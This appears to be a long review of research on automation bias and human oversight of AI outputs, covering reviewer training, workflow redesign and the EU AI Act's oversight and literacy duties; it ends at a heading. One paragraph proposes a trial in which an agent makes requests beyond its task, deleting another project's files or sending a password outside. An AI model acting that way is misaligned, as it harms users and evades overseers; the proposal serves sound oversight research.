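In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2023), Neil Perry and colleagues gave 47 people security-related programming tasks. Participants with an AI assistant wrote less secure code on most tasks than those without one, yet were more likely to believe their code was secure. Participants who trusted the assistant less and put more work into their prompts produced fewer security flaws. But these more sceptical participants may have been better programmers, so the result doesn't show that teaching people to distrust the assistant would help.

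Gustavo Sandoval and colleagues found less reason for concern in *Lost at C* (2023). Among 58 students writing a program in C, those with an AI assistant introduced serious security bugs at a rate no more than 10% higher than those without. The two studies used different tasks, and both used early models that differ greatly from the agents now in use. Their participants wrote code with an assistant, while many programmers today review long pieces of code they had no part in writing.

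Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI studied this second kind of work in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). They had contractors insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, then compared how many bugs human reviewers and specially trained models found. The models caught substantially more than the paid human reviewers. The same method of seeding errors could measure whether a course makes human reviewers better.

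Some knowledge of how a coding assistant works could help reviewers know where to look for errors. *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that can't open a data file and so guesses the names of its columns. The guess is reasonable, but the code fails or uses the wrong data. A reviewer who understands this can check the column names against the file without rejecting everything else the assistant writes. The paper sets out an online programming experiment to test whether people with more AI literacy accept less bad advice and return more readily to good advice afterwards. The experiment would show how existing knowledge relates to behaviour, but not whether a course can teach that knowledge.

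None of these studies of agents and code tested training for the people who approve the work. A simple trial could have an agent make 100 requests on an isolated computer, where it can do no real damage. Five of the requests would go beyond the task, for example by deleting files in another project or sending a password to an outside address. Before reviewing the requests, half of the participants would practise sorting requests by whether the result can be undone and checking each irreversible one against the original instructions. The researchers would then count how many of the five bad requests each group refused, and how many of the other 95.

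## Do trained reviewers judge better, or only reject more, and does the effect last?

Few studies of training report both how often people rejected wrong outputs and how often they accepted correct ones. Ibrahim and colleagues note that some researchers combine the two into a sum or a ratio, while others report them separately. Readers need the separate figures to calculate d' (how well people tell wrong outputs from right ones) and the threshold c (how reluctant they are to reject).

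### A short text and a two-hour workshop

Two of the chatbot trials give separate figures. Puppart and Aru had Estonian students read for a few minutes about ChatGPT's limits. Clerc and colleagues gave French students a two-hour workshop, then tested whether they refused prompts that lacked important information. The table adds d' and c, calculated from each group's overall rates.

| Group | Wrong answers or incomplete prompts rejected | Correct answers or complete prompts rejected | d' | c |
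|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief description of ChatGPT | 44.1% | 19.1% | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Text on its limits | 51.3% | 36.8% | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| No workshop | 33.3% | 20.8% | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Workshop | 48.5% | 25.6% | 0.62 | 0.35 |

The text on ChatGPT's limits seems to have made students more willing to reject answers, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If every answer counts as an independent observation, the difference in thresholds has a p-value of about 0.02, and the difference in d' could easily be due to chance. Both results are less certain than that because one student's answers tend to resemble one another.

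The workshop also lowered the threshold for rejecting, but here d' went up. Clerc and colleagues' own d' values are lower because they calculated d' for each student and averaged the results, and the difference was not significant. The workshop may therefore have improved students' judgement, but the evidence that it made them reject more is again stronger.

### A tutorial on people's own mistakes

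Training can also aim to reduce under-reliance. People who are bad at a task often overestimate how well they do it (the Dunning-Kruger effect), so they have little reason to take good advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) tested whether showing people their mistakes would reduce under-reliance.

The 249 participants answered multiple-choice logic questions, and after each answer they saw an AI's advice and could change their mind. They completed two batches of six questions, and in each batch the AI was right four times and wrong twice. Between the batches, everyone answered four more questions. About half the participants received a tutorial on any of these four they got wrong, which showed the correct answer and explained why it was right and why their own choice was wrong. After each batch, participants guessed how many of the six they had got right.

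The table covers the 87 people who received the tutorial and had misjudged their score on the first batch. Its first two measures count only questions on which the person and the AI disagreed and one of them was right. The last row is a weighted average of the other two.

| Group | Kept a right answer against wrong advice, before and after | Kept a wrong answer against correct advice, before and after | Final accuracy, before and after |
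|---|---|---|---|
| Underestimated their score (37) | 72%, then 30% | 32%, then 55% | 73%, then 55% |
| Overestimated their score (50) | 29%, then 52% | 76%, then 64% | 46%, then 51% |
| Both groups (87) | 47%, then 43% | 57%, then 60% | 57%, then 53% |

The first measure is a detection rate and the second a false rejection rate, so they also give a rough d'. For the two groups combined, d' was −0.25 before the tutorial and −0.44 afterwards, which means that people resisted correct advice more often than wrong advice both times. The tutorial evidently didn't make these people better judges of advice.

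He and colleagues interpret the separate rows as a benefit for people who had overrated themselves and harm to people who had underrated themselves. They suggest that the second group learned they were better than they had thought and began to feel superior to the AI. Luck could produce much the same pattern. People who guess well on six questions will probably have underestimated their scores and will probably do worse on the next six, while unlucky people will tend to overestimate their scores and then improve. Both groups did move towards the 57% average for all participants.

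The best guard against this problem is to compare everyone who received the tutorial with everyone who did not. He and colleagues found that the tutorial had no significant effect on accuracy or any measure of reliance in the second batch. The participants' guesses about their own scores did become more accurate, with the average error falling from 1.67 questions to 1.14. Some of that gain would have happened without the tutorial, because the analysis left out everyone whose first guess was exactly right.

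Accurate self-assessment may also be of limited use, because people who know how often they are right still need to know which of their answers are right. Participants averaged 57% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 67% of the time.

### General suspicion and specific knowledge

Practice in finding an AI system's faults can also cause under-reliance. Bharos (2022), in *To Err Is AI!*, had people debug an AI system, hoping that a critical look at its performance would teach them when to rely on it. The 234 participants relied on it less afterwards, but not more appropriately. A later paper on this intervention, *To Err Is AI!* (2024), justifies such training on the grounds that AI systems often have to give advice on cases unlike those used to test them, so their measured accuracy may not hold. The exercise may have failed because people saw the system's weaknesses early and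 formed a low opinion of it.

Tutorials about the specific model people will use have worked somewhat better. *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance* (Chiang and Yin, 2022) compared interactive and non-interactive tutorials, which covered either machine learning in general or the model people were about to use. An interactive tutorial about that model reduced overreliance among people who were good at the task, but no tutorial changed how much weaker performers relied on the model.

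This fits the experiments on describing where a model fails. To raise d', a lesson has to help people doubt some outputs more than others, and they need enough skill at the task to act on that doubt. But participants in Chiang and Yin's experiment already differed in skill, so another trait that goes with skill could explain who benefited.

### When extra rejections are worth their cost

Training that only lowers the threshold can still be worthwhile if missed errors are very harmful or very common. Let e be the share of the system's outputs that are wrong, M the harm of missing an error and F the harm of overturning a correct output. Extra rejections do more good than harm if

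e × (rise in detection rate) × M > (1 − e) × (rise in false rejection rate) × F

In the Estonian trial, the detection rate was 7.2 percentage points higher with the text on ChatGPT's limits, and the false rejection rate was 17.7 points higher. With half of the answers wrong, as in the trial, the benefit of the text would outweigh the harm if a missed error were more than about 2.5 times as harmful as a needless rejection. If only one answer in 20 were wrong, a missed error would have to be about 47 times as harmful. For the French workshop, the corresponding ratio is about 0.3 if half the prompts are incomplete and 6 if one in 20 is. These ratios are as uncertain as the trial results, but they depend so much on the error rate that a course that looks good in a test with many errors may do harm in an office where the software is usually right.

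The formula also assumes that rejecting a wrong output corrects the error. The Estonian students who rejected a wrong answer found the right one only about 31% of the time. If reviewers did no better, a missed error would have to be about 150 times as harmful as a needless rejection, instead of 47 times. But F is small if a rejected output goes to a colleague for a second look instead of being reversed. A hospital might accept ten unnecessary second looks at a scan to catch one tumour, but not ten unnecessary operations.

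### Trust recovers slowly after a failure

A lower threshold may not last. In *Trust, Control Strategies and Allocation of Function in Human-Machine Systems* (1992), John Lee and Neville Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant, which they could control by hand or leave to automatic controllers. People's trust fell when a fault occurred and took several trials to recover after the plant was working properly again. Lee and Moray therefore modelled trust as depending on its earlier level as well as on the plant's recent performance and faults.

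Suppose that seeing staged failures lowers trainees' trust in the software, and that each faultless session then restores a fifth of the trust still missing. About a third of the lost trust is still missing after five sessions, and about a tenth after ten. Trainees may therefore be unusually suspicious if tested the same afternoon, but much less so after a month in which the software made no visible mistakes.

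How much people check an aid does not always follow how much they trust it, however. In the Berlin experiment with 88 students, trust gradually recovered after an early failure, but checking stayed high for at least two hours. Some false impressions also persist. People whom Barg-Walkow and Rogers told too low a reliability figure still underrated their aid days later. A reviewer who rarely learns whether a rejection was right could stay too suspicious for a long time.

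### How long after training people were tested

Most of the experiments on automation bias don't show whether the effect of training lasts a month, because they tested people on the day of training. Skitka's students flew the simulator minutes after the lesson on automation bias. The participants in *Check the box!* went straight from the warning to reviewing job applicants, and the Estonian students went straight from the text to the puzzles. The study by He and colleagues took about half an hour, including the tutorial and both batches of questions.

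Clerc and colleagues tested participants two days after training, and in one Berlin experiment the gap was a week. The physicians in Pakistan had finished their course before the trial began, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show how much of any effect remained. None of these experiments shows that training kept reducing automation bias for even a month.

### A game and a video about other biases

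The best evidence that a single training session can have a lasting effect comes from research on other biases. A research agency of the US intelligence community sponsored *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) because it wanted to reduce six biases that affect intelligence analysts. These included confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, and anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information one considers. The study did not test automation bias, and its participants did not review the output of an automated system.

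Participants either watched a video of about 30 minutes or played a computer game for about an hour. The video explained three biases, gave examples and suggested remedies, such as considering other explanations. In the game, players made decisions while looking for a missing neighbour or clearing their employer of a crime. After each level, they saw how biased their decisions had been and did practice problems with immediate feedback.

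Everyone took a bias test before and after the session, and about four-fifths took another online 8 or 12 weeks later. The table shows the fall in average bias scores since the first test.

| Training | Right after the session | Weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, game | 46% | 35% (8 weeks) |
| First experiment, video | 19% | 20% (8 weeks) |
| Second experiment, game | 32% | 24% (12 weeks) |
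| Second experiment, video | 26% | 19% (12 weeks) |

The game reduced bias more than the video did immediately after the session, even though the video was better at teaching people to recognise and name the biases. In the first experiment, knowledge scores rose from about 35 to 69 out of 100 with the video and from 36 to 59 with the game. Knowing about a bias and avoiding it are evidently different skills, which may partly explain why a lecture on automation bias has so little effect.

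Morewedge and colleagues compared the two kinds of training with each other but had no untrained group, so some of the improvement could have come from taking similar tests repeatedly. Participants also knew that the tests were part of a study on bias. Still, players showed less confirmation bias even on types of question that the game had not taught.

Trying the same method on automation bias would be reasonable, because a system's recommendation can act as an anchor, and a reviewer who accepts it may then look only for evidence that it is right. Omission errors are harder to explain this way, because when the system flags nothing, the reviewer has no number to anchor on and no claim to confirm.

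### A business case up to seven weeks later

*Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) tested whether the game's effect would hold outside the laboratory. This experiment did not involve automation bias either. Business students in Paris signed up for one of several sessions with the game. Before or after their session, they also worked on a case in one of their ordinary classes, without being told that it was connected to the game.

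The researchers modelled the case on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. Each student ran a motor-racing team and had to choose whether to race or withdraw. The potential winnings favoured racing, but anyone who compared the graph of races with engine failures to the graph of races without them could see that the engine was almost certain to fail in that day's cold weather.

Of the 182 students who had already played the game, 58.8% chose to race, compared with 72.2% of the 108 who had not. *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* describes the trained students as 29% less likely to make the worse choice, which was to race, but its percentages give 19%, as does the abstract on the journal publisher's website.

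The students were not assigned at random, and those who played the game before the case scored somewhat higher on a test of reflective thinking. Sellier and colleagues adjusted for this and for grades, and the difference on the case remained. It also appeared among the 50 students who played within a day before or after doing the case, so keen students choosing early sessions are unlikely to explain all of it.

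The evidence that the effect lasted is weaker. Among the 57 students who had played the game 43 to 52 days earlier, 63.2% chose to race. That did not differ significantly from the 56.8% among students who had played within the previous 11 days, which Sellier and colleagues take as a sign that the training had not worn off. But it also did not differ significantly from the untrained students' 72.2% (p ≈ 0.24), so after six weeks the effect could have been intact or gone.

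The case also had only one right answer, so it has the same weakness as a study that counts detected errors and ignores false rejections. Trained students might have compared the graphs more carefully or become warier of any attractive option. They wrote fewer arguments for racing than untrained students (an average of 1.45 versus 2.07), but not significantly more against it, and they were less confident in their decisions. Sellier and colleagues found that lower confidence did not explain the different choices. A more direct test would add a case in which the engine was safe and racing was the better choice, to see whether trained students wrongly withdrew.

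An employer could use planted errors to run a two-sided test of this kind on automation bias. To learn how long the training lasts, it should test different reviewers after a day, three months and a year. If the same people took all three tests and learned their results each time, the planted errors would also serve as exposure training, and the employer could mistake their effect for the original course's.

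## How does training compare with changing the order of work or the display?

An employer who can't count on the effects of training to last could change how reviewers work instead. Reviewers could have fewer other duties, commit to an answer before they see the system's, or use a screen that makes errors easier to spot. These changes apply to every case, so reviewers don't have to remember them. Comparing their effects with those of training also helps in judging whether the gains from training are large or small.

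### Competing tasks

In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people fly a simulated aircraft for four half-hour sessions. Participants steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated aid monitored the engine gauges and dealt with malfunctions. The aid missed some malfunctions, which participants were supposed to catch.

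Participants whose aid had constant reliability detected 33% of its failures, while those whose aid switched between high and low reliability every ten minutes detected 82%. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. In a second experiment, participants whose only task was to watch the gauges detected nearly all the failures, whether or not the reliability changed.

The failures were therefore easy enough to see, but people missed them because they were busy with something else. The 49-percentage-point gap is more than twice the 21-point gain from Skitka's lesson on automation bias. Practice is a weak substitute for attention here, since up to an hour of it has failed to overcome complacency.

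Employers are unlikely to make a system less reliable to keep reviewers alert, but they could relieve reviewers of other duties. How much this would help in an office is uncertain, because the two experiments had only 40 participants in total and the aid failed often, missing about one malfunction in eight even at its better setting. Reviewers may stop checking a system that fails once a month, even if they have nothing else to do.

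### Deciding before seeing the system's answer

In many offices, the system's recommendation appears first and the reviewer confirms or changes it. Reversing the order means the reviewer records a decision, sees the recommendation, and then makes a final choice. The recommendation can't influence the first decision, and the reviewer has to look at the evidence to make it. But the reviewer also does the whole job every time, which uses up much of the time the system was meant to save.

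Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three "cognitive forcing" designs, which interrupt people so that they think before accepting advice. The 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI suggested replacing the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing the suggestion.

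| Measure | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but people still did much worse on those meals than people without an AI. The designs did not raise the share of right answers across all meals. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw the suggestion immediately and about 67% of the time with a forcing design.

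That five-point loss could be chance. If it is real, it would matter more with a more accurate system. If one suggestion in 20 were wrong, a 19-point gain on the wrong suggestions would add about one point to overall accuracy, while a five-point loss on the correct ones would subtract almost five.

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than a simple delay. The designs had a larger effect on people who enjoy demanding thinking. When the AI was wrong, the share of these people who found both the right ingredient and the best replacement rose from 2% to 11%. Among the others, it rose from 3% to 6%, which was not significant.

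Buçinca and colleagues cite research on medical diagnosis in which forcing designs improved accuracy more than teaching clinicians about biases did. That research supports redesign over training, but it is about clinicians' own reasoning, not their use of an automated aid.

### Right answers that people gave up

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 people in Spain to judge three defendants from witness statements. A supposed AI system rated each defendant's probability of guilt as high or low, and its rating of the last defendant contradicted the witnesses. Half the participants gave their judgement before seeing the rating, and half gave it afterwards.

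On the last case, where the AI's rating was wrong, 66.2% of participants who judged before seeing the rating were right, compared with 36.8% of those who had already seen it. Wrong advice therefore reduced accuracy, but reviewers who judge first still have to see the advice eventually. When the participants who judged first saw the rating and had to confirm or modify it, 43.2% gave the right answer. At the same step, 34.2% of the other group were right, and the difference between the groups was not significant.

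At least 17 of the 74 people who judged first therefore abandoned a right answer. Only ten people in the group endorsed the AI's rating, while 32 ended up choosing a "medium" probability of guilt. They seem to have noticed the conflict and compromised. A medium rating could be useful if it sent the case to a colleague, but it was wrong as a final decision.

A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, had a similar result. The AI was wrong on three of the cases. Of the people who judged first, 31.3% got all three right in their final answers, compared with 29.5% of the others. With groups of this size, the true effect could be from about nine percentage points worse to 13 percentage points better.

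### Physicians and a failing AI

Deciding first also failed to help in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, a trial published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026. The figures here are second-hand, from a summary of the trial in Neely (2026), *A human in the loop is not a control*, a commentary on AI governance.

Researchers gave 48 physicians an AI that helped classify heart sounds, then lowered its reliability from 90% to 60%, then 50%, then 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only 12.5% of them volunteered that the system had got worse, and 37.5% said so when asked directly. At the start, they would have been right 90% of the time if they had accepted every answer from the AI, so they were also overruling some good advice.

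One group of physicians formed a view before seeing the AI's answer. This did not improve their performance. In the last block, where the AI was always wrong, they overruled it and answered correctly 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first.

Neely does not say whether the 13-point difference was statistically significant. If each group had 24 physicians, a standard deviation of 20 points in individual scores would make it significant, but one of 25 would not. The researchers also deliberately mismatched the sounds and visual cues in the last block. Physicians who based their first view on a misleading cue may have stuck to that view, which would make deciding first a disadvantage. More than a third of the physicians were still in training, and few real systems fail so completely, so the trial is better evidence that deciding first can fail to help than that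 it does harm.

### When to read the file

Given these results, a caseworker who checks a language model's summary by reading a few pages of the file should probably read those pages before the summary. If she reads them afterwards, she may judge what is important by what the summary includes. Reading the pages first also helps her avoid omission errors, because she examines the evidence before she knows whether the system has flagged anything.

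Some participants judged guilt correctly and then changed their minds, which suggests that forming a view first is not enough to prevent automation bias. The reviewer should write down what she found and compare the summary with her notes item by item. None of these experiments tested that step, and all of them asked participants to choose an answer rather than check a text.

### The effort of correcting an error

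Some redesigns affect reviewers by making one answer more work than another. In an experiment reported in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people in the United States checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. They saw the original table and a proposed value, and marked the value correct or incorrect. Half of them also had to enter the right value whenever they marked one incorrect.

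People who had to supply the right value rejected fewer of the AI's values, so they missed more of its errors but wrongly rejected fewer correct values. They were slightly more accurate overall (68% against 66%), but the difference disappeared after adjustment for participants' characteristics and the time they took. The extra work seems to have made people more reluctant to reject a value, but not worse at telling correct values from errors.

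Whether that is good depends on the task. Four of the seven values that counted towards the accuracy score were wrong, yet the extra work did no overall harm. One correct value looked wrong to anyone unfamiliar with a technical rule, and only 21% of people accepted it, so discouraging rejections could raise accuracy on that table without improving anyone's judgement. A bank that requires written justification for every reversal should still expect its officers to let more errors through. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the output and another correct it, so that rejecting an answer creates no extra work for the person who rejects it.

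### Warnings in red

A display can also direct attention to places where there is nothing to find. Du, Liu and Xian (2026), in *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing*, had 214 university teachers mark the same Chinese course paper. Each teacher also saw a made-up report that either 7% or 87% of the text was AI-generated. Some teachers saw four sentences in red, with wording that invited them to review those passages. These sentences were conventional but had no obvious errors.

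| Reported AI content | Average mark without red highlighting | Average mark with red highlighting |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 73.3 | 71.9 |
| 87% | 60.6 | 51.6 |

The high percentage alone lowered the mark by almost 13 points, and adding the highlighting lowered it by another nine. With the low percentage, the highlighting made no significant difference. Teachers apparently treated the sentences highlighted in red as evidence once the high percentage had made them suspicious.

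The experiment measured how strongly the report influenced marks, not whether teachers could detect a wrong report. Some teachers may have thought that a paper written by AI deserved a lower mark, but the teachers also rated the paper's logical structure lower, which did not depend on who had written it. Confidence values helped pilots deal with icing, but a red mark that carries no real information can do harm because it looks informative. Du and colleagues recommend neutral reports, independent judgement and training on automation bias, but tested none of them.

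### Why the remedies disagree

Having reviewers decide before they see the AI's suggestion can protect only the answers they would get right by themselves. In the food experiment, people without an AI found the right ingredient in 49% of the meals on which the AI was wrong, so a design that made everyone ignore the wrong suggestions would still have left about half of those answers wrong. Unlike a new order of work, training in the underlying job could increase the share of answers that reviewers get right by themselves.

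Errors also differ in how hard they are to check. In the greenhouse gas experiment, people caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of figures that broke a rule for what counted as valid, even though the rules were on the screen. This 51-point gap, among the same people using the same display, is wider than the gap between constant and varying reliability in the 1993 experiment. A redesign that helps people catch misread digits may not help them catch errors that come from misunderstanding the rules.

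The time reviewers have also matters. The people who judged meals and defendants had no second task, whereas those in the 1993 experiment had to steer and manage fuel throughout. A busy reviewer who must record a judgement before seeing the system's answer could enter a quick guess and then adopt the recommendation, which would follow the procedure without adding scrutiny.

Small differences in the interface may explain some of the conflict between the food and guilt experiments. People who answered first in the food experiment could then update their own answer, whereas those who judged guilt first had to start from the AI's judgement and confirm or modify it. An employer who has reviewers answer first would do better to keep that answer on the screen as the default, although neither experiment compared the two designs.

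### Training and redesign side by side

The table compares the two kinds of remedy. "Caught" means that people noticed a failure, rejected wrong advice or gave the right answer despite it, depending on the experiment.

| Change | Caught without it | Caught with it | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Training** | | | |
| Lesson on automation bias, flying task | 36% | 57% | +21 |
| Practice with missed alarms, first missed alarm | 20% | 82% | +62 |
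| Practice with missed alarms, second missed alarm | 78% | 82% | +4 |
| Short text on ChatGPT's limits | 44% | 51% | +7 |
| **Redesign** | | | |
| Varying instead of constant reliability | 33% | 82% | +49 |
| Forcing designs, food task | 8% | 27% | +19 |
| Judging guilt first, one wrong rating | 34% | 43% | +9 |
| Judging guilt first, three wrong ratings | 30% | 31% | +2 |
| Forming a view first, heart sounds | 65% | 52% | −13 |

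These comparisons used different tasks and samples, so the table can't establish which kind of remedy works better. The differences within each kind are larger than any consistent difference between them. The largest gain from training was measured in about 20 students and had almost vanished by the next missed alarm, and redesign produced its largest gain through an undesirable change.

A fairer test would combine training and redesign in one experiment. Skitka's study and the hiring experiment each combined instruction with only a slight change to the display, so their results don't show how instruction compares with having reviewers decide first or giving them fewer duties.

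Beck and colleagues combined a stronger redesign with something close to exposure training. They varied whether people had to supply the right value, and whether the AI's first three values were all correct or all wrong. People who met three errors at the start did not catch significantly more of the later ones, whichever version of the task they had. The procedure they describe included no feedback on those three answers, so someone who accepted the wrong values and never found out had no reason to trust the system less. The Berlin students who practised with missed alarms, by contrast, learned which faults the aid had missed.

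## What training does the law require for people who oversee automated decisions?

The European Union's AI Act covers both training and system design. Article 4 requires organisations to support AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge people need to use an AI system with awareness of its limits and risks. Article 14 requires suppliers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them. Article 26 requires organisations that use those systems to assign oversight to competent, trained people.

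The Act calls the supplier a provider and the organisation using the system a deployer. If a bank buys software to score loan applicants, the bank is the deployer and the company that developed and sells it is the provider.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026. It weakened Article 4. It also postponed Articles 14 and 26 without changing their wording, so neither applies to anyone yet.

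### Article 4: AI literacy

Article 4 has applied since 2 February 2025. It covers every kind of AI system, including an ordinary chatbot. The duty of providers and deployers extends to their own staff and anyone else who operates a system on their behalf, such as an agency recruiter.

Until July 2026, they had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, a sufficient level of AI literacy. They now have to take measures to support its development, and need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing, calls this an obligation of means, which means an employer has to make a suitable effort but doesn't break the law merely because some employees learn little from it. The preamble to the Omnibus justifies the change by the burden on employers, especially small ones, but cites no evidence on whether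 literacy measures had worked.

Employers must still adapt the training to what their staff already know, where they will use the system and whom it will affect. A bank that gave its loan officers the same half-hour introduction to chatbots as the rest of its staff would have trouble showing that it had done this.

The European Commission's *AI Literacy Questions and Answers* (2025) advised that asking staff to read a system's instructions might be ineffective and insufficient, and that staff who work with high-risk systems might need further measures. It also said that Article 4 did not oblige employers to measure what employees know about AI. This advice predates the Omnibus. The amended article requires the Commission to publish practical examples and a board of member-state representatives to adopt recommendations, but it sets no deadline for either.

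*An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace*, a non-binding proposal from the think tank interface, recommends that workers who use AI in their jobs learn how their systems fail and how to verify the output. It puts people who oversee high-risk systems in a separate tier, with deeper training on their particular system.

The national market surveillance authorities that enforce product safety rules also enforce Article 4. According to Covington's *European Commission Publishes Q&A on AI Literacy*, they could not start until early August 2026, 18 months after the duty began. The Act sets no fine specifically for breaches of Article 4, so each member state chooses the penalty, which may be only a warning.

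Companies that build an AI system on their own general-purpose model can face a larger penalty. The Commission's AI Office supervises most of these systems, and the Omnibus lets it fine the company up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking any applicable part of the Act, including Article 4. But national authorities supervise unrelated employers that buy these systems.

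### Article 14: what providers have to make possible

Article 14 is the only one of the three that names automation bias. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an official web page with the amended text, gives the definition as the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output". A provider has to supply a high-risk system in a way that enables its overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

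- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for malfunctions and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias, particularly if the system gives information or recommendations for human decisions
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or to disregard or reverse its output
- stop the system safely.

The provider therefore has a duty that concerns the deployer's employees. It can build safeguards into the software, for instance by hiding a score until the reviewer has recorded a judgement. It can also identify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as a training course. Article 14 allows either approach or both, so a provider might comply without recommending any training.

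A provider has to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but the article doesn't require proof that they catch more errors as a result. It also requires a design that people can oversee effectively, and an authority could ask for evidence of this. But the article doesn't set a minimum detection rate or specify how to measure one.

The definition also fits errors of commission better than errors of omission. A loan officer who accepts a wrong "high-risk" label has relied on the system's output. If the officer instead overlooks a forged bank statement because the software flagged nothing, a regulator could call this automation bias only by counting the absence of a warning as output, although the separate point about monitoring for malfunctions might cover the error.

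A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. The deployer can't act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law.

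### Article 26: what deployers have to arrange

Deployers of high-risk systems must assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. The Act defines none of these terms. A reviewer who needs a manager's permission to overturn a recommendation probably lacks authority. Support could include enough time to read the file, but the Act doesn't limit how many cases a reviewer may handle in a day.

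Article 26 is worded more strictly than the new Article 4. An employer that sends a reviewer on a reasonable course has probably satisfied Article 4 even if the reviewer learns nothing, whereas Article 26 requires the reviewer to actually have the necessary competence and training. According to the preamble to the original Act, that competence includes an adequate level of AI literacy. The July amendment may therefore matter less for people who oversee high-risk systems than for other staff, at least once Article 26 applies.

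Article 26 doesn't mention automation bias. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions for use, so what their reviewers learn about the bias depends mainly on the provider. If the instructions require a yearly exercise with wrong recommendations, the deployer must arrange one, but if they contain only a sentence about overreliance, the deployer has no further duty specific to the bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines this uneven division of responsibility between providers and deployers.

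National authorities will enforce Article 26 and, except where the AI Office is in charge, Article 14. Breaches of either can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the ceiling is the lower of the two, and the Omnibus extended this lower ceiling to "small mid-caps", which have up to 749 employees.

### Which systems fall under which date

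The dates depend on why the Act treats a system as high-risk. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as hiring. The Omnibus postponed the duties for these systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Annex I lists product laws. AI covered by those laws is high-risk if the product needs an outside safety assessment and the AI either serves a safety function in the product or is itself the product. The Omnibus postponed the duties for these systems from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

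| System | When Articles 14 and 26 apply |
|---|---|
| Sensitive uses in Annex III, including hiring, credit scoring, eligibility for public benefits, marking students' work and remote face recognition | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under Section A of Annex I, including many medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| AI in machinery | Not directly; the Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028 |
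| AI in cars, aircraft and other products under Section B of Annex I | Not directly; each sector's own rules are to include matching requirements |

These duties would therefore apply to the loan officers, benefits officers and teachers in earlier examples eight months before they apply to radiologists. For airline pilots and drivers of partly automated cars, the requirements would depend on the rules for their sectors. The Act does not cover military systems.

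Briefings from before the final text, such as one by the law firm Osborne Clarke, still put machinery in the August 2028 group with medical devices, because negotiators moved it out of that group late. The Commission may also relax Article 14 for products in Section A if the laws specific to those products protect people at least as well. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify the cases where this applies.

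These duties will not apply to many older systems. If a provider lawfully put a system on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk rules apply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the European Union's preamble, a model qualifies if even one unit was on the market before that date, so the provider can keep selling it to new customers. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. A private bank, however, could use an unchanged scoring system after 2027 without having to provide a trained overseer under Article 26.

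### Guidelines and standards still to come

The Commission published draft guidelines in May 2026 on which systems count as high-risk. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), the draft rules out an exemption for systems with a human in the loop, because human involvement can't change a system's purpose. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High-Risk AI Systems* adds that the Commission treats oversight as a condition for compliance, so an organisation can't avoid the Act by promising that a trained person will check its system's decisions.

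The Commission's guidelines on classifying high-risk AI systems were originally due on 2 February 2026. Comments on the draft closed on 23 June, and IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reported that it was not clear when the Commission would finish. The Commission must also issue separate guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26, which could explain what counts as necessary training, but the Omnibus gives no date for them.

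Technical standards are also late, which was one of the Omnibus's reasons for postponing the high-risk duties. A provider that follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, have been drafting one on logging, transparency and human oversight (prEN 18229-1). Even when the standard is ready, the presumption will help providers with Article 14, not employers with Article 26, so it won't establish that a particular employer's course is good enough.

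### Laws that ask whether a person was really involved

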